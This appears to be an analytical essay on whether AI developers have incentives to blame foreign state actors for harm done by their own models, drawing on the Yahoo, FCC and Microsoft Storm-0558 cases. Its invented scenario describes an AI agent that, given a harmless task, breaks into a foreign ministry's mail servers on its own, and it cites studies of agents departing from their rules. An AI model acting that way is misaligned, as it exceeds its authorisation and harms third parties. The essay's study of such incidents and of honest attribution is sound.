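# Incentives for AI developers to blame foreign state actors rather than their own models

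## Four explanations of an AI incident and what each costs the developer

When an AI system takes part in a cyberattack or some other harmful event, the company that built it usually has the best evidence of what happened and why, because its servers hold the records of what people asked of the system and what it did. The company also has money and reputation at stake in the explanation. Critics have complained for years that hacked companies like to blame foreign governments, since nobody expects a private firm to hold off an intelligence service. AI developers may have a similar motive to blame a state when their own model did harm without anyone telling it to. No publicly known case shows a developer falsely blaming a state for such an act, but that leaves open whether the motive exists and how much it distorts what developers tell the public.

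### An invented case

Suppose two neighbouring countries are in a border dispute, and one of them discovers an intrusion into its foreign ministry's mail servers. The ministry's technicians trace it to an account with a commercial AI developer in a third country. An AI agent (a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps) had worked under that account for two days, found a leaked password and copied several thousand diplomatic messages. Nobody disputes that the agent did this. The ministry wants to know why, and four explanations fit the evidence it has.

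| Explanation | What happened | Who bears most of the blame | What the developer stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| State misuse | Officers of the neighbouring country's intelligence service opened the account under false names and directed the agent | The foreign government | Some trust in how it screens customers |
| Criminal misuse | A gang directed the agent, hoping to sell the messages | The gang | Rather more of that trust, because a gang is a less formidable opponent |
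| The model acting alone | The agent had a harmless task, met an obstacle and broke in without any human directing it to | The developer, as the model's maker | Confidence in every other copy of the model |
| Negligence | Staff were testing the agent's hacking skills and left a gap in its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems | The developer's staff and managers | Lawsuits, and its name for competence |

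The own-model account, in which the model acts alone, looks much more damaging to the developer than the state-misuse account. Customers can keep using a tool that spies misused, but if they read that it attacks ministries unprompted, they have a reason to stop, and regulators have a reason to block its sale. Negligence is harder to rank. Leaving a sandbox open is embarrassing and may lose the developer a lawsuit, but an engineer can close it in an afternoon, while nobody can promise to fix a model's behaviour that quickly.

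The explanations also overlap, because negligence can accompany any of the other three. The intelligence officers may have used an account that the developer should have closed weeks earlier. An agent acting alone may have reached the ministry only because somebody left the sandbox open. A developer can therefore often tell the truth about one cause and leave out another.

Attribution is a judgment about who or what carried out an action. A causal explanation is a judgment about why the action happened, and it can be wrong even when the attribution is right. In the ministry case, the attribution to the agent is secure, but everything else is open. Naming the neighbouring government is both an attribution and a causal explanation, because it adds a human culprit and gives a reason for what happened.

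*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies this distinction to 18 incidents, made public between February and September 2026, in which AI agents departed from rules or instructions. It rates confidence that an agent acted separately from confidence in the stated reason. The incidents fill 16 rows of a table. Confidence that an agent acted is high in 13 rows, but confidence in the reason is high in only one, an academic experiment on pricing. Part of this gap comes from the coding rule, which allowed a high rating for the reason only where there was a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. Still, the result suggests that identifying the model may not settle the argument about blame. The study also excludes incidents in which a human directed the misuse, so its table cannot show how often a state is responsible.

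### The argument from incentives

Companies were accused of hiding behind foreign governments before AI agents existed. Knake (2017), in *On Corporate Data Breaches, Blame the Victim*, made this complaint about Equifax, the American credit-reporting company that lost data on millions of people. Its former chief executive had told a Senate panel that one employee failed to install a patch, while the company hinted that state hackers had targeted it. Knake paraphrased the implied defence as "who can stop the Chinese?" and called it powerful, morally repugnant and bad policy. In The Outline's *Hacked American businesses are using China as a scapegoat*, the security executive Michael Lipinski called blaming a state a release of responsibility and thought it had almost become an acceptable excuse. He was discussing the health insurer Anthem, whose outside investigators had concluded with "medium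 confidence" that a foreign government stole records on 78.8 million people. Kochman (2019), in *Rise Of Nation-State Hacks Doesn't Give Cos. A Free Pass*, also noted that businesses may try to escape liability by blaming state-backed hackers.

All of these writers had in mind companies that outsiders broke into. Applied to AI developers, the argument is a reconstruction, and it runs like this:

1. The developer holds the decisive records: the prompts, the commands the agent issued, the account details and the text of the model's reasoning.
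2. The possible explanations cost the developer different amounts, and the state-misuse account costs less than the own-model account.
3. Outsiders cannot readily check which explanation is right.
4. The developer's account will therefore lean towards the cheaper explanation wherever the evidence leaves room.

The premise about records is the best supported of the four. In at least half the rows of the table by Lemieux and Abouzeid, the developer is the only source. Victims can find it very hard to tell whose model was responsible. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI later identified its own agents. The premise about checking is weaker, because a victim keeps its own logs and a wrongly accused government has good reason to protest, though a protest from a suspected government may persuade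 few people. The premise about cost needs evidence from experiments, which comes below.

A developer can be biased toward blaming foreign state actors without anyone lying. This bias can take at least four forms, which differ considerably in how culpable they are and how easy they are to detect.

The plainest way for a developer to shift blame is to lie. The company announces that foreign intelligence officers directed the agent, although its logs show that no human did. Dozens of employees may have seen those logs, and one of them might reveal the truth.

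A subtler problem is that investigators may, in good faith, demand less proof for the convenient answer. They might name a neighbouring country because someone logged in to the account from an address there, but want weeks of attempts to reproduce the behaviour before accepting that the model acted alone. Each step looks like ordinary caution, and the bias is visible only when someone compares how thoroughly the company investigated each explanation.

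With selective emphasis, every sentence in the developer's statement is true. Intelligence officers did direct the agent, but the developer emphasizes their skill and omits the alert that its own staff ignored. The University of Lynchburg's *The Blame Game* recommends something similar, saying that a company whose customers were the victims of a targeted breach must present the attack as a sophisticated, high-skill operation so that the public does not think the victims were foolish. This is honest if the attacker was skilled, but it is a problem if the company does not yet know.

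The developer can also stay silent. It recognises its own agent in the news reports but tells nobody, and the ministry, in the middle of a border dispute, concludes that the neighbours were responsible. *Can you have it both ways?*, a study of attacks that nobody claims, gives some reason to expect this. It argues that the targets of such attacks tend to feel anger, which makes them want someone to blame and makes them confident on limited evidence, while third parties looking at the same facts stay unsure. The study says that an experiment with a fictional terrorist attack gave this theory "empirical plausibility". A cyberattack by an AI agent is quite different from that scenario, but the mechanism would not require the developer to say anything false.

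### When a false claim would pay

The argument so far gives the developer a reason to prefer one answer. Whether acting on the preference is worth the risk depends on the chance of being caught, and a simple rule captures the trade. Let L_A be the loss from admitting that the model acted alone, L_S the loss when people believe that a state directed it, p the chance that someone exposes the state claim as false, and X the added loss if that happens. A false state claim pays when

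L_S + pX < L_A.

Suppose, for illustration, that L_A = 100, L_S = 40 and X = 300, in any unit. The false claim reduces the developer's loss by 60 if it holds but adds 300 if it fails, so it leaves the developer better off only while p is below 60/300, or 0.2. At p = 0.1 the expected loss is 40 + 30 = 70, which is 30 less than the loss from admitting fault. At p = 0.5 it is 40 + 150 = 190, almost twice the loss from admitting fault. Raising the chance of exposure from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore makes admission the better choice, even though the developer's preferences have not changed.

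The rule treats a company as a single decision-maker with one set of losses, but people in a company stand to lose different things. X may matter little to an executive who expects to leave within the year, and more than almost anything else to an engineer who could face questions under oath. The rule also compares only two statements, although a developer can instead say that it does not know yet.

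Often it really does not know, and here the sums change more than one might expect. Let q be the probability, on the evidence the developer has, that a state did direct the agent. Nobody can expose a true claim as false, so the expected cost of naming the state becomes

L_S + (1 − q)pX.

With q at 0.5, the threshold for p doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Exposure may also do less damage, since people tend to forgive an honest mistake sooner than a lie. If an honest mistake costs the developer 150 where a lie would cost 300, the threshold at q = 0.5 rises to 0.8, and the developer could expect to come out ahead even if outsiders would catch three out of four errors.

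Solving the same formula for q gives the level of confidence in the state's guilt above which accusing it saves the developer money. With p = 0.5 and X = 150, that threshold is 0.2, so the company could save money even by accusing a government it thinks is probably innocent. If the public punished an error as harshly as a lie, with X back at 300, the threshold would rise to 0.6. Leniency towards honest mistakes seems fair and encourages companies to report early, but it also reduces the penalty for careless accusations that benefit the company. Because the cause of an incident is uncertain, accusing a state on weak evidence is a more plausible danger than lying.

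This matters most in early reports. James Scobey, a security executive interviewed in *Shifting the Blame* (Muncaster, 2024), pointed out that companies usually have to report a breach before anyone has finished working out who did it. He saw this as one reason companies accept responsibility by default at first. A developer that suspects its own model could equally use that period of uncertainty to suggest that a foreign state was responsible.

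### What research on breaches says about blame

All of this assumes that L_S is smaller than L_A. The communication scholar Timothy Coombs developed the main theory on this point, situational crisis communication theory, to predict how much a crisis damages an organisation's reputation. People look for the causes of bad and unexpected events, and the more responsibility they assign to the organisation, the angrier they get and the less willing they are to buy from it. Coombs sorts crises into three clusters by how much responsibility people assign. They assign very little in the victim cluster, which includes natural disasters and product tampering, somewhat more for accidents such as a technical fault in a product, and the most for human error and misconduct.

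The theory predates AI agents, but the four explanations fit it fairly well. Misuse by a state or a gang resembles product tampering, a model acting alone resembles a technical fault, and an open sandbox is human error. That ordering supports the premise that blaming a state does the developer little harm. It also implies that admitting negligence does more harm than blaming the model, so where no state is a plausible culprit, a careless developer has a reason to blame a rogue AI. The comparison with a technical fault is the weakest of these, because a manufacturer can withdraw a faulty batch, whereas a developer that blames its model is usually still selling it.

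Coombs also found that a history of similar crises, or a bad prior reputation, raises the reputational threat of a victim crisis to the level of an accident. A developer that blames spies for a third incident should therefore expect less sympathy than it got for the first. Coombs's work also finds that apologising more than the situation calls for does not improve reputation further, costs more, and can make people suspect that things are worse than they had thought. A company that took this advice would be slow to volunteer that it was at fault.

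Experiments on cyberattacks support the theory under some conditions. In *Responding to Cyberattacks*, Antonetti and Baghi (2024) ran five experiments comparing apologies in which an attacked organisation claimed to be a victim, accepted responsibility or rejected it. Muncaster reports that participants in four of the experiments judged a fictional attack on a fictional organisation, while executives in the last considered a possible attack on their own. The apology that claimed victimhood did best. It worked even better when people saw the organisation as virtuous and the attacker as very competent, as most people would see a foreign intelligence service. But the advantage depended on evidence of harm and on the organisation not appearing partly responsible for the attack.

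That last condition is hard to meet, because few attacks succeed against a company that did everything right. Scobey argued that any breach implies some failure of controls. Antonetti (2025), in *Cyberattacks*, gives the example of TalkTalk, a British telecoms company that first presented itself as a victim of crime and later drew criticism for inadequate security. He advises companies to emphasize how sophisticated an attack was, but warns that claiming to be a victim can backfire once anyone proves the company was negligent. The condition may be even harder for an AI developer to meet, because the attacker used the developer's own product.

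Kuipers and Schonheit reached nearly the opposite conclusion about strategy. They studied how companies can limit reputational damage after hackers steal data, and found that admitting responsibility helps, even though the theory classifies hacking as a victim crisis. The disagreement with Antonetti and Baghi is smaller than it looks, because an experimenter can write a scenario in which the company is innocent, while the public rarely has grounds to be so sure about a real company. If real audiences assume some fault anyway, L_S is closer to L_A than in the illustrative numbers, and the incentive is weaker.

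Research is thinnest on how judgments change with the named culprit, which is the question that matters here. Graves, Acquisti and Anderson (2014) came closest to testing this in *Experimental Measurement of Attitudes Regarding Cybercrime*. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to read about Tom Smith, a fictional intruder who downloads customer records from an insurance company. One of their six experiments varied his motive: he wanted money, wanted to learn about computer security, or was an activist looking for corporate corruption. Another varied whether the company had installed the latest security updates. None had him working for a government. The paper's slides list 361 usable responses for the motive experiment and 276 for the updates experiment. Participants thought the activist significantly less blameworthy than the profit-seeker and recommended lighter sentences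 for him, so the culprit's identity does affect how people judge him. The survey also asked how responsible the company was, on a scale from one to seven, and Graves and colleagues concluded that the influences on that judgment deserve further study.

*A framework for effective corporate communication after cyber security incidents* (2020) cites an experiment by Chen and Jai that found a partial correlation between a company's responsibility for a breach and a loss of trust in it. The paper also notes that taking responsibility clearly helps a company's reputation but risks litigation. Equifax faced more than 240 lawsuits after its breach. Blaming a state does not remove that risk. The lawyers whom Kochman consulted thought that attribution probably would not matter if a company's defences were poor. If a company's insurance policy excludes acts of war, it can also lose its cover by naming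 a state.

None of these findings isolates the effect of naming a foreign government, and none concerns an AI model. They make it likely that a developer that did nothing wrong loses less by blaming a state than by blaming its model. If the developer did do something wrong, blaming a state may reduce its losses only slightly, or not at all once the facts come out. This research also leaves out some benefits. For example, a developer that catches state hackers, as Anthropic said it had in 2025, may look vigilant, which helps in a market that values security.

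### Naming a state on uncertain evidence

The chance of exposure, p, depends on how well outsiders can identify who was behind an attack, and they often cannot do so quickly or with confidence. Investigators reason from tools, infrastructure, working habits and motive, all of which an attacker can borrow or fake. Schneier's *Cell Networks Hacked by (Probable) Nation-State Attackers* describes a 2019 case in which the security company Cybereason was nearly certain that a state was behind a series of intrusions into phone networks. The tools looked typical of APT 10, a group that many believe China backs, but Cybereason's chief executive, Lior Div, would say only that the attacker was either APT 10 or somebody who wanted Cybereason to announce that it was.

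AI agents remove some of the remaining clues to who carried out an attack. Lohn (2025) observes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that if Russian and Chinese hackers have the same model write their attack scripts, the scripts no longer help to tell them apart, and that an attacker could direct an AI to imitate somebody else's style. Investigators can still look at motive, the ownership of the machines involved, and the communications of whoever gave the orders. An attacker who has to send requests to an AI company's servers also leaves logs there, which Lohn counts as a possible gain for forensic work. Outsiders benefit only if the company shares the logs and interprets them honestly.

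In the ministry case, a login from the neighbouring country is weak evidence of who was responsible. It could have come from intelligence officers, a gang renting a server there, a third government hoping to worsen the dispute, or even an AI agent acting alone that had routed its traffic through a convenient machine. A developer that wanted to blame a state could still cite the login as evidence.

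The identity of the culprit matters to the countries involved. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that the responses Americans would support after a cyberattack depend a great deal on the harm done and on who launched it. Leaders choose the response, but they do so with the public in mind. Edwards (2017) modelled the victim's problem as a game in which its best move depends on what it knows, on how vulnerable the attacker is to punishment and on what each side believes about the other. The model can be used to work out when a victim should tolerate an attack. A victim with a false belief about the attacker may therefore choose the wrong response.

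In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory worry that AI-enabled activity below the level of open conflict could turn a minor crisis into a major war, skipping the intermediate steps at which governments usually have time to reconsider. They also doubt that threats of punishment would deter an AI outside human control. A false claim that a foreign state was responsible could therefore lead the ministry's government to retaliate against neighbours who did nothing, while the model that broke into its servers keeps running.

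Developers have some reason of their own to be careful. Brett Callow, who advises victims of cyberattacks, said at a security conference in San Francisco that public attribution is "extremely risky" because it brings in third parties who may respond, perhaps with diplomatic retaliation if the third party is a state (Channel Dive, 2026). That prospect raises L_S for a developer that sells or has staff in the accused country. But most of the damage from a wrong accusation would fall on the two governments and their people, and L_S + pX excludes that damage because it includes only what the developer itself stands to lose.

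## Yahoo and the FCC: two claims of outside attack, tested by outsiders

Before anyone was selling AI agents, Yahoo and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, each blamed an outside attack for an embarrassing failure. Critics soon questioned both claims. Investigators later obtained evidence that the public had not seen. It largely supported Yahoo's claim but refuted the FCC's.

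### Yahoo's "state-sponsored actor"

On 22 September 2016, Yahoo announced that somebody had copied information on at least 500 million accounts from its network in late 2014. It blamed "what it believes is a state-sponsored actor" in its *Notice of Data Breach* and the accompanying press release, but named no country and offered no evidence. It added that thefts by such actors had become more common across the technology industry, which made its own case look less unusual.

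The timing of the disclosure invited suspicion. Two months earlier, Yahoo had agreed to sell its operating business to the telecoms company Verizon for $4.8 billion, and had stated in the published contract that it knew of no breach likely to seriously harm that business. It was now reporting an enormous breach, almost two years late. Slashdot's *The Yahoo Hackers Weren't State-Sponsored, Security Firm Says* (2016) repeated a remark from the press coverage that someone who wanted plausible deniability would say "nation-state actor" in a heartbeat.

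InfoArmor, an Arizona company that sells protection against identity theft, contradicted Yahoo's announcement six days later. *Here's Who Hacked Yahoo, According to One Cybersecurity Firm* (Reuters, in Fortune, 2016) reports that InfoArmor blamed an Eastern European criminal gang, which it said had sold the data to at least three clients, including one state-sponsored group. Andrew Komarov, InfoArmor's chief intelligence officer, had tracked the gang for three years and called it Group E. He linked it to the theft of more than two billion records from about a dozen websites, including LinkedIn and Dropbox. "Their clients are state sponsored, but not the actual hackers," he said in Fox Business' *Yahoo Hackers Were Criminals Rather Than State-Sponsored, Security Firm Says*.

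Komarov's argument rested largely on the gang's long criminal record and its practice of working for money. That is decent evidence of who broke in, but weak evidence of who asked them to. InfoArmor's own overview, reproduced by Dissent (2016) in *InfoArmor*, described the hackers as professionals hired to steal customer databases. Reuters could not verify the firm's report, and InfoArmor did not explain how it got access to the data, which may have come from a different theft. Yahoo had also been robbed of user data in 2013, in a breach that it first put at about a billion accounts and in October 2017 raised to all of its roughly three billion. Anderson, in *Yahoo Breach the Work of Cybercriminals with Nation-State Connections*, reported that InfoArmor blamed Group E for the 2013 theft. If that is correct, Yahoo and InfoArmor could both have been right about different intrusions.

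The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* sets out the allegations in a 47-count indictment of four men, announced in March 2017. Dmitry Dokuchaev and his superior Igor Sushchin were officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), and Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov were criminal hackers. Belan was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals, and Interpol members had been asked to detain him. Instead of detaining him, the two officers used him to get into Yahoo. In November and December 2014 he copied at least part of the user database and got into Yahoo's account management tool. With these the conspirators could forge cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in to a website, and open a mailbox without its password. They got into at least 6,500 accounts this way. The victims included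 Russian journalists and Russian and American officials, as one would expect of an intelligence service, but also staff of a Swiss bitcoin firm and a US airline. Baratov's job was to break into more than 80 accounts at other providers, for a commission on each.

Belan was also stealing for himself. He searched Yahoo's mail for credit card and gift card numbers, took a commission for diverting some of its search traffic, and helped a spam campaign to harvest the contacts of more than 30 million accounts. Whether or not he had any link to Group E, his case shows that a profit motive is poor evidence against a state's involvement. An investigator who saw only the spam and the gift cards would have blamed an ordinary thief and missed the officers who, prosecutors say, protected and directed him.

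An indictment is only an accusation, and three of the four defendants lived in Russia, where an American court could not easily reach them. There is better evidence that Yahoo had not invented its culprit in a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order, which Altaba (2018), as Yahoo was by then called, attached to a public filing. The order describes how Yahoo's security team tied the intrusion to hackers associated with Russia in late 2014. The team had found that the intruders were reading the mail of 26 users chosen for their connections to Russia. It reached this view well over a year before the Verizon deal, when nobody in the company was preparing a public explanation.

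The same history did Yahoo the most damage. By December 2014 its security team had established that the hackers held data on at least 108 million users, and probably on every user. The chief information security officer reported the theft to senior managers and lawyers within days. Yahoo warned only the 26 users. It told neither its auditors nor its outside lawyers, and for almost two years its reports to investors described a breach as a future risk. In the summer of 2016 it answered Verizon's questions about past breaches with a spreadsheet listing four minor ones. At about the same time, a new security chief told at least one senior manager that nation-state actors had probably taken the whole database.

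Yahoo's announcement in September then credited the discovery to "a recent investigation". There probably was one, and it may well have confirmed the theft, but a reader would naturally conclude that Yahoo had only just found out. Like the selective emphasis described earlier, the wording drew attention to the attacker and away from what the company had known.

On 24 April 2018 the SEC announced a $35 million penalty against Yahoo for misleading investors. The SEC's finding of negligence concerned Yahoo's filings, not the security of its servers, and the SEC never disputed that a state was behind the theft. Yahoo neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC (2018) described the delay in disclosing the breach as more than two years in its press release but "nearly two years" in its order. The order is more accurate, since December 2014 to September 2016 is 21 months. The law firm Davis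 Polk, in *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement*, described the action as the SEC's first against a public company over notification of a cyber breach, and noted that Yahoo had already agreed to pay shareholders $80 million to settle a class action.

Yahoo's market value also fell by nearly $1.3 billion, or 3%, the day after it announced the breach, and Verizon later took $350 million off the purchase price. Yahoo had blamed a state from the first day. Investors might have reacted worse if it had blamed a criminal gang, but there is no way to test that. Although Yahoo was right that a state was involved, that did not excuse its earlier silence. A company can be attacked by a state and still be at fault, as the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, later found when it examined an intrusion at Microsoft.

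### The FCC's "external actors"

In the spring of 2017 the FCC was moving to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. On the evening of Sunday 7 May the comedian John Oliver urged viewers of his HBO programme, *Last Week Tonight*, to file comments defending the rules, and gave them a web address for doing so. The FCC's comment system slowed until many people could not get through. The next day its chief information officer, David Bray, announced that "our analysis" had revealed several distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a server with so many requests that ordinary users cannot reach it. The FCC (2017) called these "deliberate attempts by external actors" and said the actors were not trying to file comments.

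This was convenient to believe because it blamed the overloaded system on a crime by a few vandals rather than on the many citizens who opposed the agency's plan. Senator Ron Wyden later called the story "convenient cover" for ignoring public opinion. However, he opposed the repeal and was inferring a motive.

When people questioned the claim, officials repeated it in more detail. In June 2017 the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, wrote to Wyden and Senator Brian Schatz about a "cyber-based attack". The answers sent with his letter cited "our analysis of the logs" and described automated bots running on cloud servers. A journalist then requested records, and in *Federal Communications Commission Response*, its reply to a similar freedom-of-information request, the FCC said its staff had confirmed that they had no records of the analysis. It had come from "real time observation", and nobody had written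 it down. When Gizmodo reported this, an FCC spokesman called reports that the agency lacked written documentation of the attack "categorically false".

The FCC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from inside but independently of its management, was also looking into the claim. His investigators expected to review the analysis and the logs behind it. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Federal Times' *TV host, not hackers, initiated FCC system malfunction* (2018), that they quickly learned no analysis supported the press release, nobody had done one afterwards and logs were "not readily available".

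The investigators therefore had to test the claim with other people's records and memories. Data from a contractor that handled web performance and cloud security for the FCC showed a 3,116% jump in traffic at 11:30 on the Sunday night, according to extracts in Stop the Cap!'s *FCC's Inspector General Finds Chairman Ajit Pai Made Up Claimed Denial of Service Attack* (2018). 5NEWS reported that the jump came within minutes of Oliver's appeal. A security contractor who had been able to evaluate the traffic told the investigators that most of it was a combination of "flash traffic", the surge that follows sudden popularity, and volume created by the system's own design flaws. PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* quotes the investigators' account of a conversation on 15 May 2017, a week after Bray's statement, in which an FBI agent told them that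 the bureau had no intelligence of a coordinated attack.

The FCC's own conduct also undermined its claim to Congress that it had suffered a criminal attack. Its procedures required staff to prepare certain documents after a cyberattack, but they had prepared none, and they had not referred the matter to the Department of Homeland Security. FCC officials had told the senators that the FBI agreed that this was not a "significant cyber incident", which would have explained the missing referral, but the two FBI employees whom the investigators interviewed said that nobody had raised the criteria for such an incident with them.

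The investigators concluded that Oliver's viewers and a badly designed system had probably caused the outage. Gizmodo's *Here's the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack* quotes their reasoning at length. They found a small amount of odd activity and could not entirely rule out individual attempts at an attack, but the activity was far too small to have measurably slowed the system. The FCC's explanation for the outage was therefore wrong, even if someone did send hostile traffic that night.

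The words "made up" in Gizmodo's headline go further than the report, in which the investigators called the claim "at best" a rush to judgment. They suspected three officials of breaking the law by lying to Congress and referred the matter to the Justice Department in December 2017, but prosecutors declined to bring charges. Bray may have believed what he said. According to Pai, in Next TV's *FCC Report Finds HBO's Oliver-Incented Deluge Crashed Agency's Electronic Comment System*, Bray had told the chairman's office that he was 99.9% confident that outsiders were responsible. According to a friend who spoke for Bray, the investigators never contacted him, so his side is missing, which is a real weakness in their work.

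Tony Summerlin, an adviser at the agency, said he had argued with Bray at length over the words "deliberate attempts by external actors", and Benton's *Report on Alleged Multiple Distributed Denial-Of-Service Attacks* lists the chief of staff and the agency's expert on the comment system among those who disagreed with the diagnosis. Those who blamed an outside attack seem to have acted in good faith, or close to it, and to have accepted the answer that suited them on too little proof.

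The FCC's claim differs in several ways from the accusation that AI developers might make. The FCC did not name a foreign state or anyone else, so no government had to answer a false charge or had reason to retaliate. The FCC is also a public agency with no customers to lose, and the real cause was a popular television programme, not a product acting on its own. It is still a documented case of an organisation blaming an attacker for its own system's failure, then defending the claim for more than a year without doing the analysis it said it had done.

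### What it took to settle them

Neither dispute could be settled from public information. InfoArmor knew a good deal about the market for stolen data, but it had no access to Yahoo's internal evidence or the FSB's dealings with its hackers. The FBI had help from both Yahoo and Google, and International Business Times reported that the FBI's investigation took two years. The indictment came about six months after Yahoo's announcement. In the FCC's case, a journalist took about two months to show that no written analysis existed, but this did not prove that there had been no attack. Investigators who could question the staff and the contractor established that, and they published their findings on 7 August 2018, fifteen months after Bray's statement. By then the FCC had repealed the rules that Oliver's viewers were trying to save.

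The contractor mattered because its involvement meant the FCC did not have sole control of the evidence. If the FCC had hosted and protected the system by itself, the missing logs might have left the investigators with little more than a suspicion. An AI developer that runs its agent on its own servers may have sole control of the prompts and the model's reasoning, although the victim will still have records of what the agent did on the victim's own machines.

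The penalty for a wrong or unproven claim was surprisingly small. Yahoo lost hundreds of millions of dollars over the breach and its concealment, not over its claim that a state was responsible, which held up. The FCC's claim was false, and the agency paid no fine. Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel regretted the energy and resources spent on debunking it, in her *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel in Response to FCC's Inspector General Report* (2018). The FCC Office of Inspector General (2018) had given Pai's office a draft to check for details that might endanger the system's security. Pai issued his own statement the day before the report was published, blaming Bray, who had left the agency. In the decision rule, X, the added loss from exposure, was small for the FCC and came after the decision that mattered.

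Vagueness helped keep the risk of being contradicted small. Bray blamed "external actors", which left no one in particular to deny the claim, and he published no addresses or other traces that outside experts could check. Yahoo was almost as vague but turned out to be broadly right, so a vague accusation isn't necessarily false. But an AI developer takes a risk that neither Yahoo nor the FCC took if it names a particular government and publishes indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that others can compare with their own records.

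## Microsoft in 2023: a real state attacker and the company's own failures

In July 2023 Microsoft announced that a hacking group based in China had got into its customers' email, and three days later it published indicators of compromise for others to check. In doing so it took most of the risk that Yahoo and the FCC had avoided. The accusation held up, but the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's own errors had allowed it to succeed.

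### A key to almost every mailbox

When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the provider's login system issues a token, a small piece of data that the mail server accepts instead of asking for the password again. The login system signs each token with a secret code called a signing key, so that other people can't make their own. Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* compares the signature to a "seal of validity", which other servers can check without knowing the key. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords.

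The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had such a key. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but didn't. The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but a separate flaw in Microsoft's software let it work on mail servers for companies and governments too. The group could therefore read essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

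The group used this access selectively, getting into mailboxes at 22 organisations and about 500 related personal accounts in May and June 2023. The victims included US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, US ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, while the secretary of state was preparing to visit Beijing.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alarm for unusual mailbox access, called Big Yellow Taxi, which went off on 16 June. The alarm had been wrong before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The alarm relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The Commerce Department had no such licence, so Microsoft had never collected the records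 that would have shown Commerce the earlier part of the intrusion. British investigators had the same trouble when they tried to verify what Microsoft told them. How well customers can check a company's account may therefore depend on which records the company keeps and which it charges for.

Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, which did not help the investigation. On 26 June Microsoft discovered that the intruders were using tokens that its login system had never issued. By 3 July it had revoked the key and fixed the flaw.

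Microsoft's attribution was much sounder than its first guess about the attackers' method. The company had recognised infrastructure that the group used. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US government networks, thought the campaign was consistent with a sophisticated state group, and Google linked the group to a 2009 attack on Google.

### The crash-dump explanation

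Microsoft (2023) titled its first announcement "Microsoft mitigates China-based threat actor Storm-0558 targeting of customer email". The title presents the company as the defender, although the text disclosed that the group had used one of Microsoft's keys. Some victims had even less indication that the failure was Microsoft's. The first message from Microsoft that Congressman Bacon noticed prompted him to change his password, which does not protect against forged tokens. The FBI later told him that he had done nothing wrong and that the intrusion came from a compromise affecting Microsoft.

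Microsoft still had to explain how the group had got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer able to break its encryption. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, published on 6 September 2023, a system that signed consumer tokens crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory (a crash dump). Such snapshots should leave out keys, but a timing error left the key in this one. Staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network for debugging, and Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to it.

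Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called its explanation "the most probable mechanism". But it stated the earlier steps as findings, including that the key was in the crash dump, and declared the technical investigation over. Some news reports then left out the remaining uncertainty, as in ITPro's *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks*. The more careful *Storm-0558 Update*, from the cloud security company Wiz, praised Microsoft's openness but said that the company's post raised as many questions as it answered.

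The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had no evidence that the key had ever been in a crash dump, and had only determined that this was technically possible. Microsoft realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate and told the board so in November 2023, but left the post unchanged. It told the board that the errors were "not material". When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, more than six months after publishing it and eight days before the date on the board's report. The board noted that Microsoft did this only after the board had asked repeatedly.

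In the correction, Microsoft acknowledged that it had "not found a crash dump containing the impacted key material". Its leading hypothesis was still that mistakes by its own staff had let the key out of the secure environment and that the hackers had then reached it through the engineer's account. The page has no later update.

This episode doesn't quite match the worry that companies blame states to hide their own faults. The crash-dump explanation was embarrassing to Microsoft, and the board described it as mistaken, not as a lie. It gave customers a cause that Microsoft had already dealt with, and the company's account of how the key got out included the words "this issue has been corrected" three times. The board thought that losing a key by unknown means is far more serious than losing it by known ones, because the company cannot tell whether the way in is still open. Microsoft's reasons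 for the delay are not public, but a company has an obvious interest in appearing to have found and fixed the problem. An AI developer could have the same interest whether it blames a state, its model or its staff.

### What let the group in

The board did not dispute that Storm-0558 was responsible, but it found that a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft had made the intrusion possible. Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped because the process was linked to a major outage. It had no automatic replacement ready and no alarm for keys that were too old. If it had solved any of these problems, the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023. Without a separate flaw in Microsoft's mail servers, the group could not have used the key against the State Department or the Commerce Department. Other large cloud providers had controls that could have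 blocked or detected the attack. Microsoft had also failed to notice in 2021 that an engineer from a company it had bought was connecting to its network with a compromised laptop.

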